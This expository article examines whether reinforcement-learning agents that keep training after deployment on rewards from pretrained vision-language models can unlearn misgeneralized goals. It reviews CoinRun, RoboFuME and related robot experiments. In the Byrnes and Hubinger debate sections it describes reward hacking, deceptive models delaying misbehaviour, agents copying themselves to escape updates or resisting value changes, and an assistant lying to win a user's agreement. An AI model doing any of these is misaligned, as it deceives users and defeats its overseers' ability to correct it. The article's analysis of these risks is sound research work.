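# Continued reinforcement learning after deployment: can pretrained rewards correct misgeneralized goals?

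## Misgeneralized goals and rewards from pretrained models

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers have studied it mostly in reinforcement learning, which trains behaviour with numerical rewards. One possible remedy is to keep training the agent after deployment, but this requires rewards for environments where nobody has written them. Since 2023, researchers have been obtaining these rewards from large models pretrained on images and text, especially in robotics.

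### Reinforcement learning and distribution shift

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. An agent, which may be a character in a video game or a robot arm, observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The function that maps what the agent observes to what it does is its policy. In the notation of Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

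V^π = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over all random outcomes, and the discount factor γ, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count less. The policy is usually a neural network, trained in rounds. In each round, the agent acts for a while, and then the algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the reward it had predicted. It adjusts the network's weights to make actions that did better than predicted more likely. This adjustment is called an update. Rewards change a policy only through updates, so once updates stop, the policy stays the same however badly it scores.

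Deployment is the use of the agent on real tasks, whether or not its weights still change. It usually brings distribution shift, a difference between the situations the agent meets and those it trained on. For example, the camera may hang at a different angle, or a kitchen may hold objects that no training kitchen held. Sometimes the agent causes the shift itself. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent in a small grid world to collect apples and avoid monsters. Picking up a shield let it destroy a monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, which left it in a situation it had rarely encountered in training. It kept collecting shields, though they were now useless, and picked up fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes.

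### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example of the problem and was the first to demonstrate it experimentally. The researchers used CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else gives any reward. In all 100,000 training levels the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and after 200 million training steps the agent reached it reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random accessible places and ran the agent without further training. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

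The reward was correct throughout. On the training levels, though, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward, so no update could favour the first over the second, and the network learned the second, apparently because it was easier. Going to the end is a misgeneralized goal, which means that it fitted the training situations as well as the intended goal of getting the coin, but leads to different behaviour in new ones. The agent might instead have been heading for the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall.

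"Goal" here describes behaviour and implies nothing about desires. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes in the new environment. The first treats the policy as an agent, and p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path averaged over many goals the agent might be pursuing. The second treats it as a device, a fixed rule that maps observations to actions without pursuing a goal, and p_dev(τ) is the probability of the path under that explanation. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). In a grid world small enough for the calculation, they constructed paths that ran straight to the goal's former location, and the method gave these a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. It gave a probability of 0.07 for paths that wandered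 after the starting point changed.

The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so researchers instead name a plausible wrong goal and measure how well the policy achieves it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores policies on a substitute goal that was not used in training, and shows that policies that did badly at the intended goal were earning the substitute's reward. Agents can also behave consistently after a shift, even when training did not require it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then let them choose between pairs of objects in combinations they had not trained on. In about 90 percent of the held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach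 more often.

A capability failure, by contrast, is incompetence in a new situation. Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. In training, a partner bot always visited them in the correct order, so following the partner earned reward. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they kept the normal view but used a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent crossed the terrain skilfully, followed the partner and accumulated negative reward. Doing nothing or acting at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The agent kept following the partner even though its input included its past rewards.

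Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting. Their provisional test is whether a little tuning would make the model achieve it. The right further training could therefore replace a misgeneralized goal, in this strict sense, fairly quickly, but the new setting may not provide the right training signal.

In reward misspecification, by contrast, the fault lies in the reward, which scores unintended behaviour highly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the aim is to win the race but the score comes from hitting targets. A trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and rammed other boats, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players without needing to finish the course. Langosco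 and colleagues distinguish the two faults by how well the agent does on the reward it trained on. The boat does very well, whereas the CoinRun agent does badly once its coin is moved. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur together, since designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the agent can then generalize badly from it.

### Rewards that need only images and an instruction

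A misgeneralizing agent's low score is useful only if something still computes it. In CoinRun, the game program does this from its record of where the agent and the coin are. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has no such record. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, point out that many of reinforcement learning's biggest successes came in settings with a clear reward, such as a win or a change in game score. A goal like "build a house" is hard to express in code even in a simulator. According to Lee and colleagues, rewards for real robots have typically come from people who label attempts by hand, or from hand-written formulas that break easily and take long trial and error to tune.

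A pretrained reward replaces both with a model already trained on broad data, which engineers use as is or first tune on robot data. The approach has grown quickly. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) surveys 114 methods for robots and sorts them by the question their outputs answer. Four types of output cover most of the methods relevant here: similarity between an image and a task description, a yes/no verdict on success, an estimate of progress, and a preference between two attempts at a task.

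The idea took its present shape in 2023, with similarity. A year earlier, researchers had derived rewards for written robot tasks from CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images and their captions, but they had to fine-tune it on specially built data. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP unaltered and called the method VLM-RM. CLIP contains one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its training moves the vectors of an image and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The reward is then the cosine of the angle between the vector t of the task description and the vector v of the current image:

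R = (t · v) / (‖t‖ ‖v‖)

A simulated humanoid learned to kneel using a reward from the pretrained model CLIP and the description "a humanoid robot kneeling". It also learned four of the seven other poses tested, including the splits and the lotus position, each with a 100 percent success rate as judged by a single human rater. "Hands on hips" reached 64 percent, and "arms crossed" and "standing on one leg" failed completely. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the humanoid's round feet may make the one-legged pose impossible. Kneeling succeeded only with the largest of four CLIP models, while the other three had a success rate of zero. It also depended on how the simulator looked, with a success rate of 36 percent with the original textures, 91 percent with more realistic ones, and 100 percent with both realistic textures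 and a better camera angle. A pretrained reward has its own training distribution, so it can be affected by distribution shift just as a policy can.

In the same year, Baumli and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the similarity into a binary reward. Their method compares the image with descriptions of the desired goal and of other goals, converts the similarities into probabilities, and gives a reward of 1 if the desired goal's probability passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. CLIP's weights stayed fixed while the policy trained, so the reward was frozen. The agents had to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house and open apps on an emulated Android phone. They never received the true reward, but the researchers logged it, and it rose along with CLIP's, though a gap remained between the two. The true reward never fell while CLIP's kept rising within the training budget, but it might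 have in a longer run. The prompt's wording had a marked effect, and describing the finished state, as in "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", worked better than "Open [TASK]".

A model can also judge an agent's success by answering a direct question. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) tuned a model on human answers to questions about short video clips, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?"

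Yes/no rewards give an agent no guidance until it first succeeds, whereas estimates of progress can guide it before then. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, had a frozen model assign each frame of a robot video a completion percentage from 0 to 100. When the model saw the frames in order, it tended to return steadily rising numbers whatever the video showed, so the researchers shuffled the frames and kept only the first as an anchor. Lee and colleagues use a coarser scale, with one score from 1 to 5 for a whole execution. In their simulated tests, policies learned clearly better from learned progress scores than from a learned yes/no reward.

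The last form avoids absolute scores. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, showed a vision-language model two images and asked which came closer to the goal, for instance a cloth folded diagonally from corner to corner. They then fitted a reward function r to the answers, using the rule that the model prefers image B to image A with probability

e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

so that a larger difference in reward means a more certain preference. This reward is not frozen, since the fitting continues on new images while the policy trains. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) extends the question from single images to stretches of behaviour, with three frames from each. Newer systems combine the forms. The model that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) present in *ROBOMETER* takes one video and an instruction and returns progress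 and success for every frame; given a second video, it also returns a preference between the two executions.

All of these pretrained rewards take camera images and an instruction as input, and a deployed robot has both. A simulator's reward instead requires exact positions and contacts from the simulation, which is why Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call it "privileged" in *Large Reward Models*. Wang and colleagues had to write only a new goal description for each new environment; the rest of the prompt stayed the same across their seven tasks. They do assume that success is visible in the images. Rocamonde and colleagues add that the reward will be misspecified if the description leaves out something people care about, or if the model generalizes poorly from the text.

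A pretrained model can compute rewards from an agent's camera images and instructions, so reinforcement learning can keep updating the agent's policy with experience from deployment, even where no one prepared a reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) assumes for simplicity that training stops at deployment, but it allows that further training could adapt a model to distribution shifts, and it identifies timing as a key uncertainty. The question is whether an agent that continues training this way can unlearn a misgeneralized goal before that goal does serious harm.

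## The argument that further training corrects a wrong goal

A misgeneralized goal survives training because no training situation made it cost enough reward. Deployment can supply such situations. If a reward still scores what the agent does in them, further updates should favour the intended goal. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. In the new environment, the reward scores the intended behaviour above the misgeneralized one.
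2. The policy produces experience that shows the difference.
3. Updates on that experience change the goal, and not only one behaviour.
4. All this happens before the wrong goal does serious harm.

The conclusion is that continued training corrects the wrong goal.

Suppose the CoinRun researchers had moved the coin and kept training. The game would still have rewarded only the coin, so premise 1 would have held. Premise 2 would have held only if the agent sometimes ran into a coin, perhaps because one lay on its route. If it always missed, every attempt would have scored 0, and the updates could not have reinforced one behaviour over another. Premise 3 would have required the network to learn to seek coins anywhere, not just to pick up those on its way right. Premise 4 is easy to meet in a video game. Shah and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on more varied data, and this prevented the misgeneralization.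 Such a network can therefore learn the intended goal when its experience distinguishes seeking the coin from moving right, although in that experiment the varied training took place before deployment.

A little evidence may not be enough for premise 2. The agent that kept collecting useless shields had earned reward for eating some apples in training and never for collecting shields, so its experience already contained evidence that only apples are rewarded. But training had so many monsters that an agent that always preferred shields did well anyway. In the new experience, pursuing the wrong goal has to earn noticeably less reward than pursuing the right one.

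### Seeing a reward without learning from it

The argument applies only to agents whose weights change. Having past rewards in its input did not correct the agent that followed its partner to coloured spheres in the wrong order, an example that Shah and colleagues call Cultural Transmission. Ideally, it would have followed the partner to the first two spheres, registered the penalty at the second, and begun to explore for itself, but it kept following the partner.

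In training, following the partner had always been a good strategy, so the network had little chance to learn that a penalty means the partner is wrong. Its weights were fixed during the test, so it received the penalties as inputs, but they did not change how it processed information. A learning algorithm given the same penalties would have made following less likely. Similarly, a pretrained reward does not correct a deployed robot's goal if its score is only shown to the robot or recorded in a log.

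An agent can adapt without weight changes if earlier training has taught it to respond to feedback. But this ability is also learned, and it can fail in new situations like any other learned ability. The agent's original developers proposed training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn when to follow them and when not to.

### Why a wrong goal might correct itself

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose agents that keep learning while in use, from measurable consequences such as exam results or heart rate. They expect this to have some safety benefits. A fixed system can become badly suited to a changing world, but an agent that keeps learning could recognize that its behaviour distresses people and change it. The reward could also adapt, because user feedback would tune the network that computes it. If an agent were maximizing paperclip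 production, signs of human concern could alter its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton add that none of this guarantees perfect alignment. If the reward is frozen, any correction has to come from changes to the agent's policy.

Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that agents built on Silver and Sutton's plan would eventually become dangerous. However, he later told a commenter that goal misgeneralization "usually corrects itself" in agents that learn continuously.

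Byrnes has in mind actor-critic agents, which learn a value function V alongside their policy. V(s) estimates how much reward will follow from situation s. The agent judges plans by this estimate, because the real reward arrives only after it has acted. In familiar situations the estimate is usually good. In new ones it can be far off, and a plan that serves a misgeneralized goal can look excellent. When the agent carries out the plan, though, it receives an actual reward r and moves to a situation s′. In the standard method, temporal difference learning, the algorithm then computes how wrong the estimate was:

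δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

It corrects the estimate by a small fraction α of that error:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Suppose a CoinRun agent estimates the value of reaching the right-hand end of a level at 10, but the coin is elsewhere and no further reward follows. The prediction error δ on the first visit is then −10. If the learning rate α is 0.1, the first visit lowers the estimate to 9, the second lowers it to 8.1, and after seven visits it is below 5. Eventually another plan has a higher estimated value, and by then the situation is no longer new to the agent.

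A major advantage of this process is that designers don't have to foresee the problem. The usual remedy, more varied training, requires them to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment, which Shah and colleagues regard as a core difficulty. They imagine an assistant that learned to book restaurant tables for a user named Alice before the COVID-19 pandemic, and that keeps booking them when she would rather meet her friends by video call. Few designers would have included a pandemic in the training data, but with continued training they would not have needed to, because Alice's refusals could lower the reward for restaurant bookings.

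Byrnes makes two exceptions, for irreversible actions and for situations that the agent deliberately avoids. If an agent plans to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward function, Byrnes writes, an update after the fact "is already too late". Avoidance can also prevent correction. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted, so the strong reward it would produce in the brain never changes their learned values. Some people with an addiction take medication that makes the drug less rewarding. This is sensible from their point of view, but a programmer who relied on reward to shape an agent would lose control of the result if the agent did the same.

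Even where the correction works, it moves the agent towards whatever the reward measures. Byrnes points out that people invented video games, ice cream and social media, which reliably trigger the brain's innate rewards and would have been very hard to predict from human life 100,000 years ago. Byrnes thinks a strong learner will also find unexpected ways to trigger its rewards. If an agent with a fitness goal forced its user to exercise endlessly, further learning would soon stop this behaviour if the reward was low, but entrench it if the reward was high. The commenter suggested that early training, while the agent is still too weak to coerce anyone, could teach it that coercion is bad. Byrnes replied with a comparison to chess programs, which learn that losing the queen is bad but still discover when to sacrifice it. Continued training can therefore remove a useful inhibition as well as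 a harmful goal, and the argument depends heavily on premise 1.

### The case for never switching learning off

In *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) make a separate argument for continued training, based on performance. They object to the usual practice of training a policy, freezing it, and retraining it when its results get worse. They call a deployment "measurable" if the agent lacks the capacity or resources to find the best policy but still receives a reward. They argue that the best agents in such deployments never stop learning, because no policy they can reach is good enough for everything they will meet. The world also keeps changing. A recommendation system alters its users' tastes, machines wear out, the people in charge revise their aims, and events occur that were absent from training.

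Two commercial systems support this argument. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers need only one and a half to two hours to release a model, collect users' reactions and train on them. The updated system showed 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that matches drivers with passengers and keeps learning from live results. It brought in more than $30 million in additional annual revenue.

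Frequent updates on live rewards are thus practical on a very large scale and can improve results. But neither system is known to have started with a misgeneralized goal, and the gains are in quantities such as acceptance and revenue, which are weak evidence of what a policy would pursue in a new situation. Behdin and colleagues also simulate a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A fixed policy fails as friction builds up, while one that keeps learning copes. Continued learning corrects a capability failure here, since the goal was right from the start.

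Behdin and colleagues restrict their claim to deployments where a trustworthy reward exists. A robot vacuum cleaner gets thorough feedback in a well-instrumented factory but only sporadic feedback in a home. Pretrained rewards are an attempt to fill this gap, but they make a deployment measurable only to the extent that they deserve trust. Behdin and colleagues answer the objection that a fixed, thoroughly tested policy is safer by arguing that such a policy also becomes unsafe as the world changes, unless people intervene. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. They also warn that agents may treat rare events with very bad rewards as impossible. An agent that has to learn about such an event from its own reward must experience it at least once, which makes premise 4 harder to defend.

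### No guarantee about the next action

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues that learning during deployment hardly changes the problem. In a very simple learning agent, the policy π has weights θₜ at step t. The agent takes action aₜ in situation sₜ, receives reward rₜ, and then the algorithm updates the weights:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more likely, so a high reward makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The action aₜ depends on θₜ, which reflects only the rewards up to step t − 1, so the reward rₜ comes too late to affect it. At every step, then, the agent is in the same position as one that trained on steps 1 to t − 1 and was deployed at step t. Learning online for n steps makes a wrong goal no less likely than n steps of ordinary training would,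 and the situation that exposes the goal may come at step n + 1. Hubinger sees one practical difference, which counts against online learning, because people usually isolate a training environment from the outside world but not a deployment.

An obvious reply is that the update at step t will at least stop the system from misbehaving the same way again. Hubinger answers that people can always try to bring a system under control after it misbehaves, and that an outcome is catastrophic precisely when such attempts no longer help. Hubinger therefore wants guarantees about the worst case.

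Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the Cultural Transmission example, agrees that the line between training and testing is not crucial. Whenever a system acts, its current situation is the test and all its earlier experience is the training. Shah says a misgeneralized goal might lead the system to break the learning process, for example by running a copy of itself on a server where no updates reach it. Shah and colleagues trained an agent continuously in a small simulated forest, and it usually cut down every tree before it learned to cut fewer.

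Hubinger's equivalence is sound, but it does not contradict Byrnes. By step t + 1, the mistake made at step t is part of the training data, and Byrnes's claim is about what happens from then on. The equivalence supports the case for correction in one respect, because n steps of deployment are n steps of training in the environment where the two goals lead to different behavior. But the equivalence also shows that an agent is not safe in a new situation just because it is still learning.

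The person who asked Hubinger the question suggested another benefit. A deceptive model, which pursues a different goal but behaves well so that nobody modifies it, might wait longer to misbehave if every lapse led to a quick update. Hubinger agreed but doubted that this was a benefit, since early misbehaviour that people can still undo would serve as a warning.

### Silent rewards and agents that resist change

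The commenter who debated with Byrnes thought the argument covered only "slightly new cases". On some important questions, different goals may earn the same reward. One person may come to care about all minds that can feel, including any that run on computers, and another only about biological humans. According to the commenter, the innate human reward system does not penalize either conclusion. Many goals can fit every reward an agent has received, and if they also earn equal reward in the new situation, no amount of further training will favor one over another. Premise 1 then fails even though every reward is correct.

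Byrnes disputed the example, arguing that merely believing a program is suffering might trigger people's social instincts and so produce a reward. More broadly, the commenter expected AI systems to take on problems so hard that people could not judge the solutions, and Byrnes agreed that no reward function for judging behaviour would remain reliable all the way to superintelligence.

The same difficulty arises in more ordinary cases. In the imagined example from Shah and colleagues, Alice turns down the restaurant, the assistant tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch COVID-19, and she gives in. If the reward were based on her agreement, the lie would count as a success.

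The commenter also expected that an AI system, once coherent enough, would act to prevent further changes to its values. Byrnes accepted this as an important special case of irreversible action. Developers today fix an agent by switching it off, changing the reward or the environment, and training it again. Byrnes similarly argues that a sufficiently capable planner would treat that prospect as an obstacle to plan around, much as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch.

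Continued training may also introduce new wrong goals. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), an essay on agents built from language models, says that when someone sees an agent misgeneralize, developers can quickly retrain it to handle such situations properly, which may be more robust than rewriting its instructions. However, the essay cautions that methods that teach skills well during deployment may not work for alignment. Developers can select training environments carefully before release, but afterwards an agent learns from whatever its job rewards. The essay compares this to people who bill by the hour and gradually become less honest about their time. Such changes are also harder to check for. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that evaluators normally test a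 fixed snapshot of a model, and a model that keeps learning drifts away from it.

### How common the exceptions are

The participants disagree less than their exchanges suggest. Nobody disputes that a training update comes after the action it responds to, that it cannot undo some actions, or that a reward cannot correct an agent's behavior in situations the agent never enters. Byrnes calls these special cases and expects misgeneralization to correct itself in most others. The commenter sees them as central, because the most capable systems would be the most likely to resist change and to work where the reward is uninformative. Hubinger is less concerned with how often these cases occur, since one unrecoverable action is enough for correction to fail. The person who questioned Hubinger preferred to estimate probabilities, thinking that worst-case guarantees may be unattainable.

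Average behaviour is a reasonable standard for a low-stakes deployment, where a few bad decisions do little harm, but a poor one where a single decision can do lasting damage.

Whether the argument holds also depends on the agent. Byrnes was thinking of future algorithms that explore a wide range of strategies, and conceded that reinforcement learning can get stuck in a poor one. A robot arm that folds cloth can break things, but it cannot copy itself to another server. It is much more likely to repeat a familiar movement and never try the one that would earn more reward. A stronger agent would probably explore better, which may make premise 2 easier to satisfy. But it would also have more ways to do something irreversible, which may make premise 4 harder to satisfy.

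Premise 3 received the least attention in these exchanges. Byrnes writes that after the update the agent is no longer misgeneralizing "in that particular way". An agent could stop running to the right-hand end of the levels it has retried but still do so in the next new level.

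## How a deployed robot keeps training on a pretrained reward

Physical robots have been practising on rewards from vision-language models since at least 2023, so much of the technology the argument depends on already exists. Engineers built it to make robots fail less often, so most of their results are about reducing incompetence in robots that were already attempting the right task. Only one case below, a coding assistant, clearly involves an agent that competently did something its developers did not want.

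### One round of practice

Suppose a robot arm has to fold a cloth. Engineers first train its policy on demonstrations, which are recordings of people steering the arm through the task, until it succeeds some of the time. Practice then repeats five steps:

1. The policy attempts the task. It takes in camera images and the instruction, and puts out arm movements many times a second.
2. A reward model scores the camera record. It may answer whether the cloth is folded, or estimate how much closer each movement brought the arm to finishing.
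3. A computer stores the experience in a replay buffer. Each entry holds what the robot saw, what it did, the score, and what it saw next.
4. A learning algorithm draws batches of entries from the buffer and updates the policy.
5. A person or the robot itself unfolds the cloth, and the next attempt begins.

The reward model can be much slower than the policy because its scores aren't needed until the next update. Engineers can therefore use a larger model for the reward than for controlling the arm.

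Resetting the scene is harder for a physical robot than in a simulator, where a command restores the starting position. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and other agents that improve through their own practice, points out that no program can set the state of the physical world, so each reset takes physical work. In most of the systems below, people still do some of that work.

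A person or a program also has to choose what the robot practises. Language models can now write new practice tasks, each with its own test of success, but the survey finds that existing checks do not establish whether a changing set of tasks remains consistent with a fixed goal. In RoboGen, which generates tasks for simulated robots, 19 of 155 tasks failed because of errors in the scene or the reward. A robot that sets its own tasks could therefore drift from the intended goal even if the reward model scored every task correctly. The systems described here avoid this problem because people choose their tasks.

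### RoboFuME: a few hours of practice on a yes/no reward

*Robot Fine-Tuning Made Easy* (Yang, Mark and colleagues, 2023) introduced RoboFuME, an early system that runs the whole loop on a real robot arm. For each task, it needs about 1,000 recordings of related behaviour from a public dataset, made at another institution with different objects and camera positions. It also needs 50 demonstrations of the task, 50 of undoing it, and fewer than 20 recordings of failures.

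The reward comes from MiniGPT-4, a vision-language model. GPT-4 turns the name of the task into a question, such as "is green cabbage placed in the sink?", and MiniGPT-4 receives the question with the current camera image. The reward is 1 if MiniGPT-4 gives "yes" a higher probability than "no", and 0 otherwise. MiniGPT-4 did this poorly before fine-tuning, so Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the recordings. They labelled the last three images of every demonstration "yes" and all earlier images "no", and added the images of failures. The reward therefore counts a scene as a success if it looks like the end of a demonstration.

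The policy learns from a critic, a network Q(s, a) that estimates how much reward will follow if the robot takes action a in situation s. A critic trained only on recordings can badly overrate actions that the recordings do not contain. The algorithm, calibrated Q-learning, therefore lowers the critic's estimates for the policy's own actions, but never below the total reward that the recorded behaviour earned. This floor keeps the estimates on a realistic scale, so the policy can keep improving when real practice starts.

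Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

L = L_RL + λ L_BC

L_RL is the reinforcement learning term. L_BC is an imitation term that grows as the policy departs from the demonstrations, and λ weights it so that the two terms are similar in size. The imitation term is included because MiniGPT-4 scores some images as successes when the task is not done, and a policy trained on reward alone can learn to produce these false positives. When Yang and colleagues left the imitation term out, the robot's behaviour got worse during training.

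This protection could be a drawback if the robot had learned a misgeneralized goal, because the demonstrations may fit that goal too. If every demonstration in CoinRun ended at a coin by the right-hand wall, an imitation term would keep training the agent to run right even after someone had moved the coin.

During practice, a single policy does both the task and its reversal, depending on the instruction it receives. It tries to fold the cloth until MiniGPT-4 labels the attempt a success or 150 steps have passed. The instruction then changes, and the policy tries to unfold the cloth, which resets the scene and gives it more practice. After every step, the algorithm stores the new experience and updates the policy. People still straightened the cloth every 15 to 25 attempts and reset other objects every 30 to 35. Tasks in a toy kitchen also stopped often because the arm pushed too hard, for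 instance near the edge of the sink.

Yang and colleagues tested five tasks, each with 30,000 steps of practice, which took two to four hours. The figures are success rates over 20 trials, except for candy sweeping, where they are the average share of the seven candies that ended up in the right part of the tray.

| Task | Imitation only | RoboFuME before practice | RoboFuME after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
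| Cover a cube with a cloth | 45% | 60% | 80% |
| Fold a cloth | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| Sweep candies | 31% | 47% | 66% |
| Put a lid on a pot | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| Move a pot from sink to rack | 45% | 35% | 55% |

The faults that practice removed were capability failures, since the robot had been attempting the right thing from the start. Before practice, the arm tended to overshoot after its first sweep and press against the border of the tray. Afterwards, it made several sweeps in a row. In the two pot tasks, it became more likely to try again after missing its grip.

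These gains came from a surprisingly inaccurate reward. For three of the tasks, Yang and colleagues compared the rewards MiniGPT-4 gave during practice with a hand-built measure of success. In the cloth-covering task, MiniGPT-4 failed to reward 81 percent of the images that showed a success and wrongly rewarded 6 percent of those that did not. Because successes were rare, only 15 percent of the images it rewarded showed one, compared with 92 percent in cloth folding. They argue that missed successes do less damage than false positives, because a policy can exploit only the latter. Many of the wrongly rewarded images may have been close to successes, but the error rates don't show whether they were.

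Pretraining mattered in a simulated version of the system, where a small network trained from scratch on the same images did not produce a reward that improved the policy. VIP, a pretrained method that measures how similar an image is to a picture of the goal, also failed to produce one, because the policy exploited VIP's false positives.

Yang and colleagues also ran a test relevant to premise 3, that updates change more than one behaviour. When they put unfamiliar objects in the background of the candy task, the practised policy fell from 66 to 45 percent and the unpractised one from 47 to 31 percent, so both kept about two thirds of their scores. A policy trained by imitation alone fell from 31 to 3 percent. Practice made the robot better at sweeping but hardly changed its robustness to an altered scene, which it already had before practice.

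### A reward from predicted time to success

In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) derived a reward from predictions of how long the robot still needs, so that it has guidance before its first success. They tuned PaLI, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, on demonstrations to predict both the demonstrator's action, which makes it usable as a policy, and the number of time steps remaining until the goal. One tuned copy then practised as the policy, while another stayed frozen and supplied the reward.

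Let d(o, g) be the average number of steps that the frozen copy expects the robot to need to reach goal g, given the observation o. The reward for the action at step t is the drop in this number:

r_t = d(o_t, g) − d(o_{t+1}, g)

If the model expects 40 more steps before a movement and 37 after it, the reward is 3. If the robot then drops the object and the expected number rises to 60, the reward is −23. The same prediction also serves as a success detector:

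success(o, g) = 1 if d(o, g) ≤ s, and 0 otherwise

where s is a very small number of steps. This turned out to be much more reliable than training the model to give a separate yes/no verdict. In a simulated task in which two arms fit a peg into a socket, the predictions were sensitive enough to change when the socket began to slip from one gripper, a movement that only one of the cameras showed, and barely.

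After an attempt, the algorithm adds up the rewards that followed each action, with a discount factor γ of 0.9:

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

It then applies the update rule of the simple learning agent in Hubinger's argument, with R_t in place of the single reward.

A short derivation shows what the reward favours. Imagine that a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches the goal. The value of a situation to the demonstrators, V(o, g), is then the number of points they would still lose, which is −d(o, g). Substituting this into the reward gives

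r_t = V(o_{t+1}, g) − V(o_t, g) = (1 − γ) V(o_{t+1}, g) + [γ V(o_{t+1}, g) − V(o_t, g)]

The term in square brackets is a standard form of reward shaping, which gives guidance at every step without changing which policy is best. The remaining term is highest in situations where the demonstrators would soon have finished the task. The reward therefore draws the policy towards situations that the demonstrators handled well, much as the imitation term does in RoboFuME. In a situation that no demonstrator faced, the reward depends on how well the model can estimate how long they would have taken to finish.

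The main tests used LanguageTable, in which an arm pushes coloured blocks around a board on instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". On real robots, about 20 hours of practice raised the success rate from about 62 to about 87 percent, while adding only about 3 percent to the number of recorded attempts at such tasks. One operator supervised three or four robots and intervened only when a block fell off the table or nobody had shuffled the blocks for five minutes. In simulation, practice that added 10 percent to the robot's total experience raised success from 45 to 75 percent, while eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60 percent.

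The arm can fail at an instruction like this by pushing the blue moon clumsily or by competently pushing the wrong block. The second is a wrong-object failure, in which the robot competently performs the instructed action on an object that the instruction did not name. Wrong-object failures are the closest thing in these experiments to pursuing a wrong goal. Both kinds of failure lower the success rate, so a rise in that rate does not show which kind became rarer.

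Ghasemipour and colleagues also ran into limits of the reward. In the peg task, the camera images could not show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so they had the simulator add a bonus on completion. Success rates could also fall when practice continued past the point of best performance. They suggest that the policy may be over-optimizing the reward, and that practice needs better rules for when to stop.

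### Practice with an object that no demonstration contained

The experiment most relevant to a deployed agent is Ghasemipour and colleagues' BananaTable. They replaced the blocks with a toy banana and had the robot push it to various places on the board. The robot data contained no bananas, so the policy and the frozen reward both had to rely on what PaLI had learned from images and text. An inaccurate push makes the banana spin in place instead of moving in the intended direction. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, the success rate rose from about 63 to 85 percent, and the policy learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips.

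The frozen model scored the attempts well enough for practice to help, even though no engineer wrote a reward for bananas. This supports a mild form of premise 1. The shift was modest, though, since the task was still to push something across the same kind of table. With a 63 percent success rate, the policy evidently had the intended goal of moving the banana to the right place and lacked technique. The experiment did not set that goal against a competing one that the policy had learned.

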